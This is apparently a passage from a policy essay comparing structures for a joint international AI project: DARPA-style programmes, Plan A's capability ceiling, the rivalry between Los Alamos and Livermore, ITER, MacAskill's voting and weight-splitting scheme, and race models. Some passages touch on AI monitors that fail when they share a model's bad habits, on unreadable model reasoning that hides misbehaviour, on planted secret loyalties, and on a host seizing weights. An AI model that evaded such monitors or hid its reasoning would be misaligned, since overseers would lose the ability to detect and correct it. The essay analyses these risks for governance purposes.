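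The European Future AI Initiative's promised compute equals roughly a seventh of one such campus, if the chips are similar. It could run several small research programmes, but not several frontier models.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a design for an institution. It borrows from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which gives individual programme managers money and unusual freedom to pursue ambitious goals. In the proposed institution, programme directors would report directly to the leaders, who could not add layers of management without permission from a board of the member countries' representatives.

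A director would start with a three-month trial period, then defend a plan before the leaders and independent experts. The plan would include the resources needed, measures of success and checkpoints for outside review. After approval, the director would have considerable freedom for five to seven years. Some programmes would pay universities and companies to do the work, while those with dangerous or sensitive results would use teams inside the institution.

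Petropoulos and colleagues expect most programmes in their blueprint to fail. They suggest that it would be enough if about 10% met their goals, because the successes would matter so much. If programmes succeed or fail independently, ten with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success, almost the same as three with a 30% chance each. Three with a 10% chance each give only 27%, so a project that funds programmes with a low chance of success needs many of them.

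The blueprint would reserve at least 25% of compute and staff spending for basic research into making AI understandable and reliable, because leaders might otherwise slowly move resources to whatever produces quick results. It would also keep member countries out of decisions about individual programmes, since a government might favour programmes that help its own industries.

The programmes would compete mainly at the start, when directors apply for funding. After that, one might build a large model while another designed chips or gathered health data, and none would have to beat another to continue. The blueprint also provides for systems engineers, technically trained staff who would follow the work of the whole institution and connect teams that need each other. This design gives the project variety with fairly little rivalry, but few programmes would have a direct reason to look for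 faults in another's work. Independent expert boards would do most of that checking.

DARPA's model may also work poorly for very large training runs. DARPA can easily stop a small university project, but it is much harder to cancel a programme that has used a large share of the joint project's chips for a year, even if everybody agreed at the start that it would probably fail.

### Separate companies under a shared ceiling

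In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario describing what it thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The methods include slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Plan A therefore calls for governments to cooperate closely without merging the developers.

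In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026), who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains how this would work. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and move nearly all existing ones into data centres that both countries can inspect. From the early 2030s, existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would go on training models there. The models would have to stay below a capability ceiling, which the two governments would raise together at the same rate, and everybody in the world could use them. In the mid-2030s, the governments would stop raising the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts and use the models to work on alignment.

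The ceiling removes much of the reward for cutting corners. A company that skips three months of tests still can't release a model above the limit, so it gains at most three months at a level that its rivals will soon reach. Plan A also reduces the reward for reaching each new level first, by making nearly all research public, apart from the weights, some training data and a few other details. If a company found a better training method, its competitors could copy it almost at once.

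One of the plan's examples is models that reason in a form people can't read. Many researchers would prefer to avoid them, since readable reasoning helps people notice bad behaviour, but companies have a reason to explore them in case a rival does first. If everyone could see everyone else's research, a company could safely leave the idea alone, because it would notice if a rival took it up.

Separate companies would also do some of the checking. Alexander describes AIs from other companies and countries watching everything a model does and reporting anything suspicious to people. This is a stronger use of rivalry than a review before release, because it continues while the model is working. It would work less well if the watching models had learned the same bad habits as the model.

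By the plan's own rough estimate, about two thirds of new algorithmic ideas would leak to secret projects if nearly all research were public, compared with about 14% if researchers and auditors worked in sealed data centres. The plan's designers accept these leaks because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. They admit they are not security experts.

Under Plan A the companies stay separate, with their own staff, owners and data centres, but a joint project could set the same kind of ceiling for its own teams. The first team to reach the ceiling would have to spend its spare time on testing or on making its model cheaper to run, and would not be rewarded with a bigger training run.

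Someone still has to set the ceiling on what competing teams may do. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the plan details how to inspect chips but not how to decide what the companies may do with them. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds in 2031 that models might be able to keep learning while they work. This would be very valuable, but regulators approve models by testing them before release, and a model that keeps learning could gain new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other by phone until both agree to a ban.

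The critique argues that governments would hesitate to make their economies vulnerable to each other without knowing how they would settle such a dispute. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that even muddling through would be better than today's situation. That may be right for two rival powers that will not accept being outvoted. A joint project has less reason to leave the question open, because its members would already have agreed to a common board, which could vote on the ceiling.

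Measuring a model against the ceiling would be hard in either case, and teams would have an incentive to stop looking for new abilities once their model was close to it.

### Los Alamos and Livermore

The closest historical precedent for competing teams inside one government programme is the American nuclear weapons effort. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, designed all the country's nuclear explosives until 1952. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and President Truman decided a few months later to continue work on a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon.

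Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb since the war, thought Los Alamos was giving it too little attention. He campaigned for a second laboratory and found allies in Congress and the Air Force. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, now chaired the scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme. He and most of the other advisers opposed the plan, partly because it would take scarce scientists away from a laboratory that was already doing the job. The Commission eventually gave way, and the new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952.

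Teller's complaint soon looked weaker, because Los Alamos exploded the first hydrogen device at the beginning of November, before Livermore had tested anything. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, produced much smaller explosions than its designers had expected, and its first hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, also fell far short. Yet later in the decade it designed a hydrogen warhead small and light enough for Polaris, the first American missile that submarines could launch from underwater. Livermore had few past successes to protect, so it had good reason to try unusual designs, and some of them worked.

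The competition between the Los Alamos and Livermore nuclear weapons laboratories was very close to what a joint AI project with competing teams would look like. The US government paid for both laboratories, and the University of California managed both for decades. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) now oversees them. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a study for the US government, describes formal competitions in which a team from each laboratory produced a design. A third laboratory, Sandia, engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons and supported each side with a separate branch.

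The government needed two groups of nuclear designers, each with its own computers and test crews, and two groups of engineers to help them. It is hard to say what this duplication was worth, because nobody can know how well Los Alamos would have done with all the money and staff. Oppenheimer's objection about scarce talent resembles Brundage's argument for pooling AI experts, and the first hydrogen test suggests that the objection had some merit. Polaris is the best evidence that the duplication was worthwhile.

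Having two laboratories also created two organisations with an interest in more weapons work. They competed to design the next warhead but agreed that there should be one. In 1978 the directors of both laboratories argued to President Carter against a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. AI teams inside a joint project could similarly criticise each other's models accurately and still all tell the project's governments that the next training run should go ahead.

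The laboratories had a much better way to judge their work than an AI project would have. A nuclear test showed whether a design worked, and it also tested the computer programs and the designers' judgement. After the United States stopped testing in 1992, the National Academies explain, the laboratories had to rely much more on expert reviews. Some reviews were internal, and in others one laboratory examined the other's work. The reviewers looked for possible problems in a weapon and identified the available solutions.

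An AI project would be in a similar position from the beginning. It can measure how well a model writes software, but no single test shows that a model is safe. Its reviewers would also have only a few years' experience with models like the ones they were reviewing, whereas the weapons designers had the records of more than a thousand American tests.

The 2015 study found that peer review at the laboratories was robust but that "the state of design competition is not robust". This suggests that two teams can keep checking each other's work after most of the competition for new designs has ended. If so, a joint project might be able to keep the checking without a constant race. The laboratories had permanent jobs and separate expertise, so a reviewer at Livermore didn't need to take work from Los Alamos to have a reason to be thorough.

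The National Academies still saw the lack of competition as a problem. They recommended that the NNSA propose a new competition so that designers could practise all the skills needed to design a weapon. Reviewers need those skills too, so a team that only reviews may slowly become worse at it. The recommendation calls for some caution, because the NNSA sponsored the study and the laboratories would gain money and work from a new competition. But the argument about practice seems sound. Designers could get much of that practice by building prototypes that aren't intended for service, and an AI project could do something similar with small models that it never releases.

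### Choosing a winner

Down-selection means ending or merging all but the most promising of several parallel efforts. A joint project with competing teams would eventually have to do this, because it could not pay for several full-size training runs indefinitely. The 66% chance in the earlier example depends on all three approaches continuing until their results are clear. If the project picks one before it has any evidence, the chance falls back to 30%, and the project has already paid for three teams.

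Early results can also mislead. If the Atomic Energy Commission had judged its two laboratories only on their 1954 tests, it would have closed Livermore, which had produced one disappointment after another but later designed the Polaris warhead. A project can reduce this risk by waiting longer to choose, though this duplicates more work, or by keeping two teams when it can't yet tell which is better.

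Teams resist down-selection partly because people may lose their jobs, their standing and years of work. Many will also sincerely believe that their approach needs only a few more months, and they may be right, since they know more about it than the people judging them. The judges therefore have to rely on information from teams that want to survive. A team under threat has a reason to report its best results and delay reporting worrying ones. In formal models of AI races, much the same fear of losing leads developers to spend too little on safety.

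A team may also appeal to somebody more powerful than the project's leaders. Livermore owed its existence to this kind of lobbying, and a laboratory that employs thousands of people can usually expect help from its local politicians. In a joint AI project, a team could appeal to the governments that fund it. The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint would give each programme an end date from the start to avoid such fights. A team then knows when its work will finish, and its leaders don't have to announce that it has lost to another team.

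Another advantage of the weapons laboratories was that each competition chose a design for a particular weapon, and the losing laboratory stayed open and could compete for the next one. In 2007 the NNSA chose Livermore's design over Los Alamos's for the new Reliable Replacement Warhead, and planned to keep developing some of the losing design's more innovative features. Congress stopped funding the warhead within a year, but both laboratories survived.

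Losing would be more serious for an AI team if the project gave the winner all the compute for the next generation of models. Without large training runs, the losing team would struggle to stay at the frontier and would have little chance of winning the next contest. Guaranteeing it a share of compute after the decision would help. The project could also ask the losing team to attack the winner's model before each gate. Its members would know how to build such models and would have no stake in the winner's success, although the winners might suspect them of trying to reopen the decision.

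## The case for national teams

The leaders of a joint project would find it much harder to close a competing team that a member government pays, houses and can order home than one they employ themselves. Supporters of national teams see that independence as a strength, while people who fear that a member will leave the project see it as the main danger.

The most practical argument for national teams is that a country gets more for its money by spending it at home. A parliament that sends €500 million abroad for the joint project gets a vote on a board, while one that spends it at home also gets a data centre, jobs and trained researchers. Large scientific projects often let members supply equipment or services in place of some of their cash contribution. The European Future AI Initiative may do something similar, since its governments plan to supply GPU-hours.

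A national team also gives its government people who can judge the other members' claims. A country with only a seat on the board has to trust the model's builders when they say the next training run is safe. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which advised the US government on how to prevent an atomic arms race, concluded that any controlling organisation needs to know as much about the work as the people doing it, and must do its own research to keep up. The report was about an international agency, but a government that votes on training runs needs much the same knowledge.

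Finally, if several countries have chips, weights and trained staff, no host country can seize everything. If all the data centres are in one country, the project depends on who wins that country's elections.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made this last argument in detail in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), which proposed that a group of democracies fund research laboratories in several countries. The laboratories would build AI systems to defend people against rogue AIs, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. An umbrella organisation would set common safety standards and might pool the laboratories' compute and some of their funding.

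If one of the democracies collapsed, or one laboratory lost control of its AI, the others would have systems of similar strength. Bengio also expected separate laboratories to progress faster, because each could try its own approach and share the results confidentially with the rest. He called this mix of slight rivalry and collaboration "coopetition", and noted that a few laboratories made most of the early advances in deep learning.

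Bengio, however, wanted the laboratories to be independent non-profit organisations rather than government teams. Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance, which he worried a government would want from a laboratory it paid for. His network would spread the work across countries but try to remove the national loyalty. A parliament might be less willing to pay for a laboratory that it couldn't direct, although its country would still get the jobs and skills.

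The protection lasts only while the laboratories remain roughly equal. They would have to share nearly everything that makes models more capable, and each would need enough compute to use it. If one laboratory develops a flawed training method, sharing may spread the flaw to the others. More sites also give spies more chances. If, for illustration, each of five laboratories independently had a 5% chance of losing its secrets in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 23%. Spreading the work therefore makes it much less likely that one country will end up with everything, but more likely that outsiders will obtain some of the project's secrets.

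### The Oxford blueprint

Bengio also contributed to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a more detailed plan that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published two years later. The plan addresses what it calls bridge powers, which are countries with substantial AI talent and resources but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. By its figures, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute in 2025, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

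Abecassis and colleagues compared a partnership with three alternatives: buying access to foreign models, adopting models whose weights are public, and supporting national companies. They rejected supporting national companies because separate national efforts would duplicate infrastructure and still fall behind. They projected that in 2028 a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion and the computing cluster for it $20.6 billion. If seven countries each bought such a cluster, they would spend about $144 billion in total. Abecassis and colleagues warned that these projections were unreliable, and other forecasts were much higher.

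The partnership would instead have a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, because a frontier project needs many skilled people in one place. Members could contribute money, compute, data or staff, and would share the right to use the results. Some training could run across data centres in several countries, although chips in one place would perform somewhat better. Each country's companies could adapt the shared model, much as in the "Pre-Training Project" described in the previous section.

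This gives a parliament plenty of work to pay for at home, but it does less to help a government judge the project. Engineers in a country without a core facility would learn to adapt and test a finished model, but they would learn little about training one from scratch, which is when somebody could introduce a hidden flaw.

Abecassis and colleagues also thought that the partnership could "call home" leading researchers. They found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers came from, or worked in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who emigrated decades ago and may not want to return. Citations are also a poor guide to who can manage a large training run today. National pride might still help with recruitment, as it has in other fields.

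### MacAskill's proposal

The blueprint leaves out the United States, so it avoids the problem of one member being far stronger than the rest. William MacAskill addressed that problem in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He described the proposal as work in progress and expected many of the specifics to be wrong.

He suggested nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share secret intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips. Votes would depend on investment. The United States would have 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed to stop training their own frontier models, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy shares but not vote.

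A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions would include releasing a model's weights, setting the limits on its goals and choosing which company should build it.

If companies bought all of the 23% and every other share carried a vote, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or about 67.5%, and could pass the two-thirds test by itself. It would then need other founders only because of the separate requirement for six founders. The voting rule in the proposal's draft treaty leaves that requirement out, so negotiators who copied the draft would remove the main limit on American power.

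MacAskill added physical safeguards in case the United States ignored the votes. Half of the data centres would be on American soil and half in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder part of the key, so that unlocking them would require six founders to agree. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s how to divide a key so that any six of nine parts recover it and five reveal nothing.

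Both safeguards have practical limits. A model needs usable weights to run, so a host that seized a working data centre might be able to copy them from the machines. MacAskill included splitting the weights only "if technically feasible". The host would also control the building and could try to disable the switch before anyone used it. MacAskill did not say how many leaders would have to agree to use the switch. If one leader could use it alone, a small member could stop the whole project during an unrelated trade dispute, but if several had to agree, the host might finish its takeover before they did.

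The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the models, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Countries would share control of the models, but the research would not be divided by nation. Germany, for example, would hold part of the weights, have access to a kill switch and sit on the board, but the engineers would probably work for an American company. German officials could refuse to unlock a model, but they might not know enough to tell when to refuse.

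The proposal therefore leaves open how to organise the researchers. Hiring one company would produce something close to an integrated team, and hiring two would produce competing teams. Either way, the other members would need their own experts inside the companies or in a separate checking team.

### ITER: dividing one machine among seven members

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is the main test of dividing a large technical project by country. The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building it together. The EU pays nearly half and the others about 9% each.

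Most of the contributions arrive as finished parts. Each member has a domestic agency, such as Europe's Fusion for Energy, which pays companies and laboratories to make that member's share. The central ITER Organization oversees the design, sets technical standards and assembles the parts. By the end of 2013 it had signed agreements with the domestic agencies covering about 82% of the value of these parts, according to Motojima (2013), then ITER's director-general.

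ITER's members keep much of their spending and skills at home. For example, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee developed parts of the American heating system. But this has not made their parliaments reliable funders, and when only one country makes a part, a shortfall in its budget can delay everyone else. The United States left ITER in 1999 and returned in 2003, as Physics Today's *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER* recounts. In 2014 Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that funded the American share, threatened to remove the $150 million the government had requested for the following year. The head of the American project office said that even the full $150 million would be too little to avoid delays, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014).

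ITER's founding agreement requires an independent management review every two years. William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge, led the 2013 review, which warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". His team said that the central leadership was weak and lacked urgency, and that the central staff did not see their own success as depending on that of the domestic agencies, as they should have. When agencies disagreed with the central managers, they sometimes bypassed them by appealing to their governments' delegates on the ITER Council, which governs the project.

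The review made 11 recommendations, including a new director-general and a simpler bureaucracy. *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (Fusion Power Associates, 2014) reported that the review also called for a realistic schedule and stronger systems engineering, which ensures that separately designed parts fit together. A team from India had raised many of the same management problems in 2011, but it took Madia's review to persuade the council, which accepted all 11 recommendations.

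National bargaining also affected appointments. Japan got the right to name the first director-general as consolation for losing the competition to host the reactor, and the members later let it name the second, Osamu Motojima. Motojima said that he could not always appoint the best-qualified people regardless of nationality. Robert Iotti, the American who chaired the council in 2014, replied that Motojima had the power to do so but had not always been willing to resist political pressure. Both accounts suggest that there was political pressure over appointments.

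ITER's schedule slipped repeatedly. In the table below, deuterium-tritium operation means running the reactor on the fuel it needs to produce large amounts of fusion power. The first two rows come from World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project*, the third from Nuclear News' *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035* (2024), and the last from slides by ITER's Alain Becoulet.

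| Schedule | First operation | Deuterium-tritium operation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2018 | 2026 |
| 2010 | November 2019 | March 2027 |
| 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

The first-operation dates are not strictly comparable, because earlier plans began with a brief, low-energy test, while the 2024 plan begins with research on a more complete machine (World Nuclear News, *ITER's proposed new timeline*). The 13-year delay to deuterium-tritium operation is a fairer measure.

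Costs also rose. The original estimate for the whole reactor was €5 billion, and the 2024 plan added roughly that much to a budget that had already grown well beyond it, according to IFPiLM's *ITER's new project baseline*. The expected US contribution rose from $1.1 billion in 2005 to $3.9 billion by 2014, according to AIP's *Report Reviews Challenges to US ITER Program*. The total is hard to calculate because each member works out the cost of its parts in its own currency, and the project adds them up in a virtual currency of its own.

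It is hard to say how much of this came from dividing the work by country. Nobody had built a fusion reactor on this scale before, and Becoulet listed Covid, problems with the regulator and unrealistic plans among the causes of the latest delay. He also listed late deliveries and poor quality, which are easier to trace to dividing the work this way. Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks* described defective welds on cooling pipes and misaligned surfaces where sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel had to join. Manufacturers in South Korea and Europe had shared the work on the vessel.

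Better management helped, though less than it first seemed to. In 2016 the US Department of Energy judged that ITER had improved substantially under Motojima's successor, Bernard Bigot (*US Participation in the ITER Project*, 2016), but the schedule adopted that year still failed. ITER (2025) reported that it was slightly ahead of schedule and under budget in both 2024 and 2025, measured against its 2024 plan. That is encouraging, but ITER's own managers drew up that plan after the delays had happened.

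An AI project would have some advantages over a fusion project. Its teams could send each other data and code in minutes rather than shipping heavy machinery, and they could fix a faulty training method more easily than a faulty weld. But they would also revise their plans much more often, and each change could reopen an agreement between governments. If Japan prepared the data while France ran the tests, a delay in Japan would hold up the work in France. Delays could also do more harm, because an AI project with a serious rival might lose its lead in a few months, while a fusion reactor can still be useful if it arrives several years late.

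### Breakout

A project can avoid ITER's problem of fitting parts together by letting each country build a whole model, but this makes breakout easier. Breakout means that a member leaves with people, chips or weights and continues alone. A country that left ITER would take the skill to make some of the parts, which is of little use without a reactor. A national team with its own frontier model could resume training within days of leaving.

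The arguments for national teams therefore conflict. A team that understands every stage of building a model can check the other members' claims, but it can also build one without them. Limiting a team to its own part makes it safer to include but less able to judge the whole project.

Barnard and colleagues faced a similar choice in 1946, when they wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report as consultants to a State Department committee. They rejected a popular proposal to let each country run its own atomic programme, with inspectors to check that nobody was making bombs. Peaceful and military programmes shared most of the same steps, so inspectors would have to work out what a country intended. Guarding a single uranium enrichment plant could take 300 inspectors, and the consultants doubted that talented people would want such dreary and suspicious work.

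The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants, while countries remained free to do safer work. Any dangerous plant run by a country would then be a warning sign, whatever its stated purpose. MacAskill's proposal includes a version of this rule, under which members would need permission for any training run above 10^27 calculations and would have to show that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The rule is harder to enforce for AI, because the same chips can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next.

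The consultants also thought a country might one day seize the Authority's plants on its territory. Guards could do little to prevent that, so *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among the nations. If one country seized those inside its borders, the others would still have their own. The seizure would also warn everybody a year or more before the country could make enough bombs to matter in a war. Keeping only small stocks of weak material would help to preserve that delay.

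Frontier AI offers much less time. A country that took a model's weights could run the model the same day. Splitting the weights would restore part of the delay, since a country without all of them would have to train another model, which takes weeks or months even for people who know how.

The geographical balance is also hard to achieve. By the count that Abecassis and colleagues used, the United States had AI compute equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, and the other G7 countries together had 79,000. If the United States left a joint project, it could combine the chips it seized with those it had outside the project. Putting half of the project's data centres abroad would leave the remaining members with some compute, but far less than the United States. A partnership without either superpower could achieve a better balance. The EU plans five "gigafactories"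 with more than 100,000 advanced chips each. If five member countries each hosted one, a country that left would take about a fifth of those chips, and the other four would keep the rest.

### Mixed-nationality teams

The opposite of national teams is mixed teams, in which people from different countries can see what their colleagues do. The 1946 consultants wanted the Authority to recruit staff from many countries, giving "much weight to geographical and national distribution". Their plan therefore divided the plants, but not their staff, by country.

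The staff would also do much of the inspecting as part of their ordinary work. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes researchers who would visit national laboratories to give technical advice and notice anything suspicious while there. The consultants thought that this would work much better than sending people whose only job was to look for cheating, because the visitors would understand the work and their hosts would have a reason to welcome them.

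In a joint AI project, an engineer from South Korea could work on the same training run as colleagues from Canada and the Netherlands. She would see the training data, the changes to the code and any unusual copying of weights. Anybody who wanted to give the model a secret loyalty would have to hide it from people whose governments would be among the victims. The project could strengthen this protection by requiring staff from at least three countries to approve any copy of the weights, and by preventing any one nationality from forming a majority at a site.

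Mixed teams offer less protection against an open takeover. If soldiers surround the data centre, foreign engineers can warn their governments and go home, but the host keeps the machines. The knowledge the engineers take home would help the other members rebuild, but it would also let more countries start a rival project. Dividing up the secrets, as Brundage suggests, would reduce that risk but make it harder for colleagues to notice a problem.

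Governments never tried the 1946 plan. The United States presented a revised version to the United Nations that June, and the Soviet Union rejected it. People from dozens of countries built each of CERN's two main detectors, so mixed teams can work on a large scale, but nobody has tested them against a member that was planning to leave. Mixed teams can also fail because staff on loan from a government may worry more about their careers at home than about the project. ITER's central staff came from all the member countries, and the disputes over its senior posts show what can happen when governments treat places in a mixed team as national property.

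## Whether rivalry inside one project recreates the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) recommended encouraging rival AI teams to merge because they expected fewer, friendlier teams to take fewer risks. Forethought expects less benefit from a merger, because teams could still race inside a single project and governments could instead reduce racing by regulating separate projects.

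Whether rivalry inside one project recreates the race depends mostly on what a team would still lose if another team in the project succeeded first. Armstrong and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of a race that helps show when teams under one leadership would have a reason to cut their testing.

### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

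A team that builds a safe AI gets 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 10, most teams are so far apart in skill that dropping every precaution would rarely change the winner. If µ is 0.1, the teams are almost equally skilled, and whichever takes the fewest precautions will usually win.

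Armstrong and colleagues looked for the safety level at which no team could do better by changing its own level while the others kept theirs, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose n teams have the same safety level, s, and one of them lowers its own by a small amount, d. Its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Taking a safe win from a rival is worth e × s, so the team gains d × e × s/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by d, so it loses d/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(e × n). If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

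Extra teams lower safety because each team has a smaller chance of winning. Each team therefore loses less by being careless, while a small cut in safety improves its chances by as much as it would with fewer teams.

Armstrong and colleagues also modelled the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. The table shows the risk of disaster from their formulas when µ is 1, meaning that the best possible team leads the worst by as much as a team gains from dropping every precaution.

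| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0% | 40% | 22% |

Lowering enmity can reduce risk more than cutting the number of teams. Five teams with an enmity of 0.1 face a lower risk than two with an enmity of 1, whatever the teams know about capability. Low enmity doesn't remove the risk, though. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions, so a team that became more careful would mostly make a weaker, less careful team more likely to win.

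Adding teams can also lower the risk when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

### When cutting tests pays

Suppose two teams in a joint project each have a safety level of 0.9 and a 50% chance of winning. If one team skips some tests, its safety falls to 0.7 and its chance of winning rises to 70%.

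If a team stays careful, its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (1 − e), or 0.9 − 0.45e, where e is enmity. If it cuts its tests, its expected reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 × (1 − e), or 0.76 − 0.27e. Cutting tests is better only when 0.18e is more than 0.14, so when e is above about 0.78.

If the other team has already cut its tests, staying careful is worth 0.76 − 0.49e, because the careful team wins only 30% of the time and its less careful rival wins the rest. Cutting its own tests too is worth 0.7 − 0.35e, which is better when enmity e is above about 0.43.

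| Enmity | Both careful | This team cuts alone | Rival cuts alone | Both cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

At an enmity of 1, each team does better by cutting its tests whatever the other does. When both cut them, both end up worse off than if they had stayed careful, and the risk of disaster rises from 10% to 30%. At 0.6, neither team has a reason to cut first, but each would cut if the other did, so a false rumour that one team had cut its tests could start a race. At 0.25, a team would stay careful even if it knew that its rival hadn't. The designers of a joint project should therefore aim for the lower threshold, since they can't expect teams to trust each other completely.

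### How a project sets enmity

The leaders of a joint project decide much of what its teams can lose to each other, while a company has little control over how much it would lose to a competitor. In the model, enmity is 1 minus the ratio of the losing team's reward to the winner's. If the loser gets a fifth of the winner's compute, jobs and standing, enmity is 0.8, and each team in the example has a reason to cut its tests even if the other hasn't. If the loser gets 60%, enmity is 0.4, and neither team would cut its tests even if the other did. Los Alamos and Livermore both stayed open whichever won a design competition, which probably kept enmity between them well below 1.

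Leaders can't control all of the hostility between teams. Researchers care about being first, and some may sincerely believe that the other team's method is dangerous. If the teams are national, much of the hostility comes from governments. A member government will lose little from another country's team winning if everybody gets the same access to the model, but it will lose a great deal if the winning country also gets the next data centre.

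The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, including the team that caused it. In a real project, a team may collect its reward before anyone finds the flaw in its AI system. Suppose that half of the flaws in the example are found only after the project has handed out compute and promotions, so everyone receives the same rewards as after a safe win. A team then gains from being the first to cut tests when enmity exceeds about 0.37, compared with 0.78 when every flaw is found immediately. A project with weak testing would therefore need to keep its teams' rewards much closer together than one with good testing.

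### Whether teams should know each other's progress

Surprisingly, risk in the model is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A strong team has a reason to cut its precautions if it knows a rival is close, but can be careful if it knows it is far ahead. This complicates a joint project, because mutual red teaming requires teams to see each other's models.

No real project could keep its teams ignorant of their own abilities, so it can only choose whether they also know each other's results. The table is somewhat reassuring, because sharing results is safer when enmity is low. With two teams and an enmity of 0.1, the risk is 10% when they share their results and 39% when they don't.

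*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes a stronger argument for openness. In its model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. Each firm sees what the other is doing and can respond.

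Whether the two firms slow down depends on how dangerous it is to race. When the danger is low, both race. When it is high, racing stops being an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other to the pace of safety research. In between, either outcome can last. Faster progress in safety research and more patient firms both favour slowing down.

Fudenberg and Koh also give a condition for two firms that are level to earn more by keeping pace with safety research than by racing forever. If racing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety research advances at half of full speed, the risk of disaster from racing has to be at least (1 − 0.5) × 20%, or 10% a year. Even then, each firm may race if it expects the other to.

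Restraint becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide new abilities before releasing them, because a firm that breaks the truce can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

The two models give different results because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level only once, so they can't punish a rival for cutting corners or reward it for restraint. Teams that work together for years would be more like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, except shortly before the project picks a winner. A team that expects to close if it loses has little reason to worry about how its rival will respond next year. A project could share results freely for most of the year, then show capability scores only to its leaders and testers in the last weeks before a decision. Staff would probably still hear rumours, but these would be harder to act on than a ranking.

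### Dividing a fixed budget

If a project adds a team without adding money, there is less for each team. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this problem for companies. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the company down. In the model, when more companies share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

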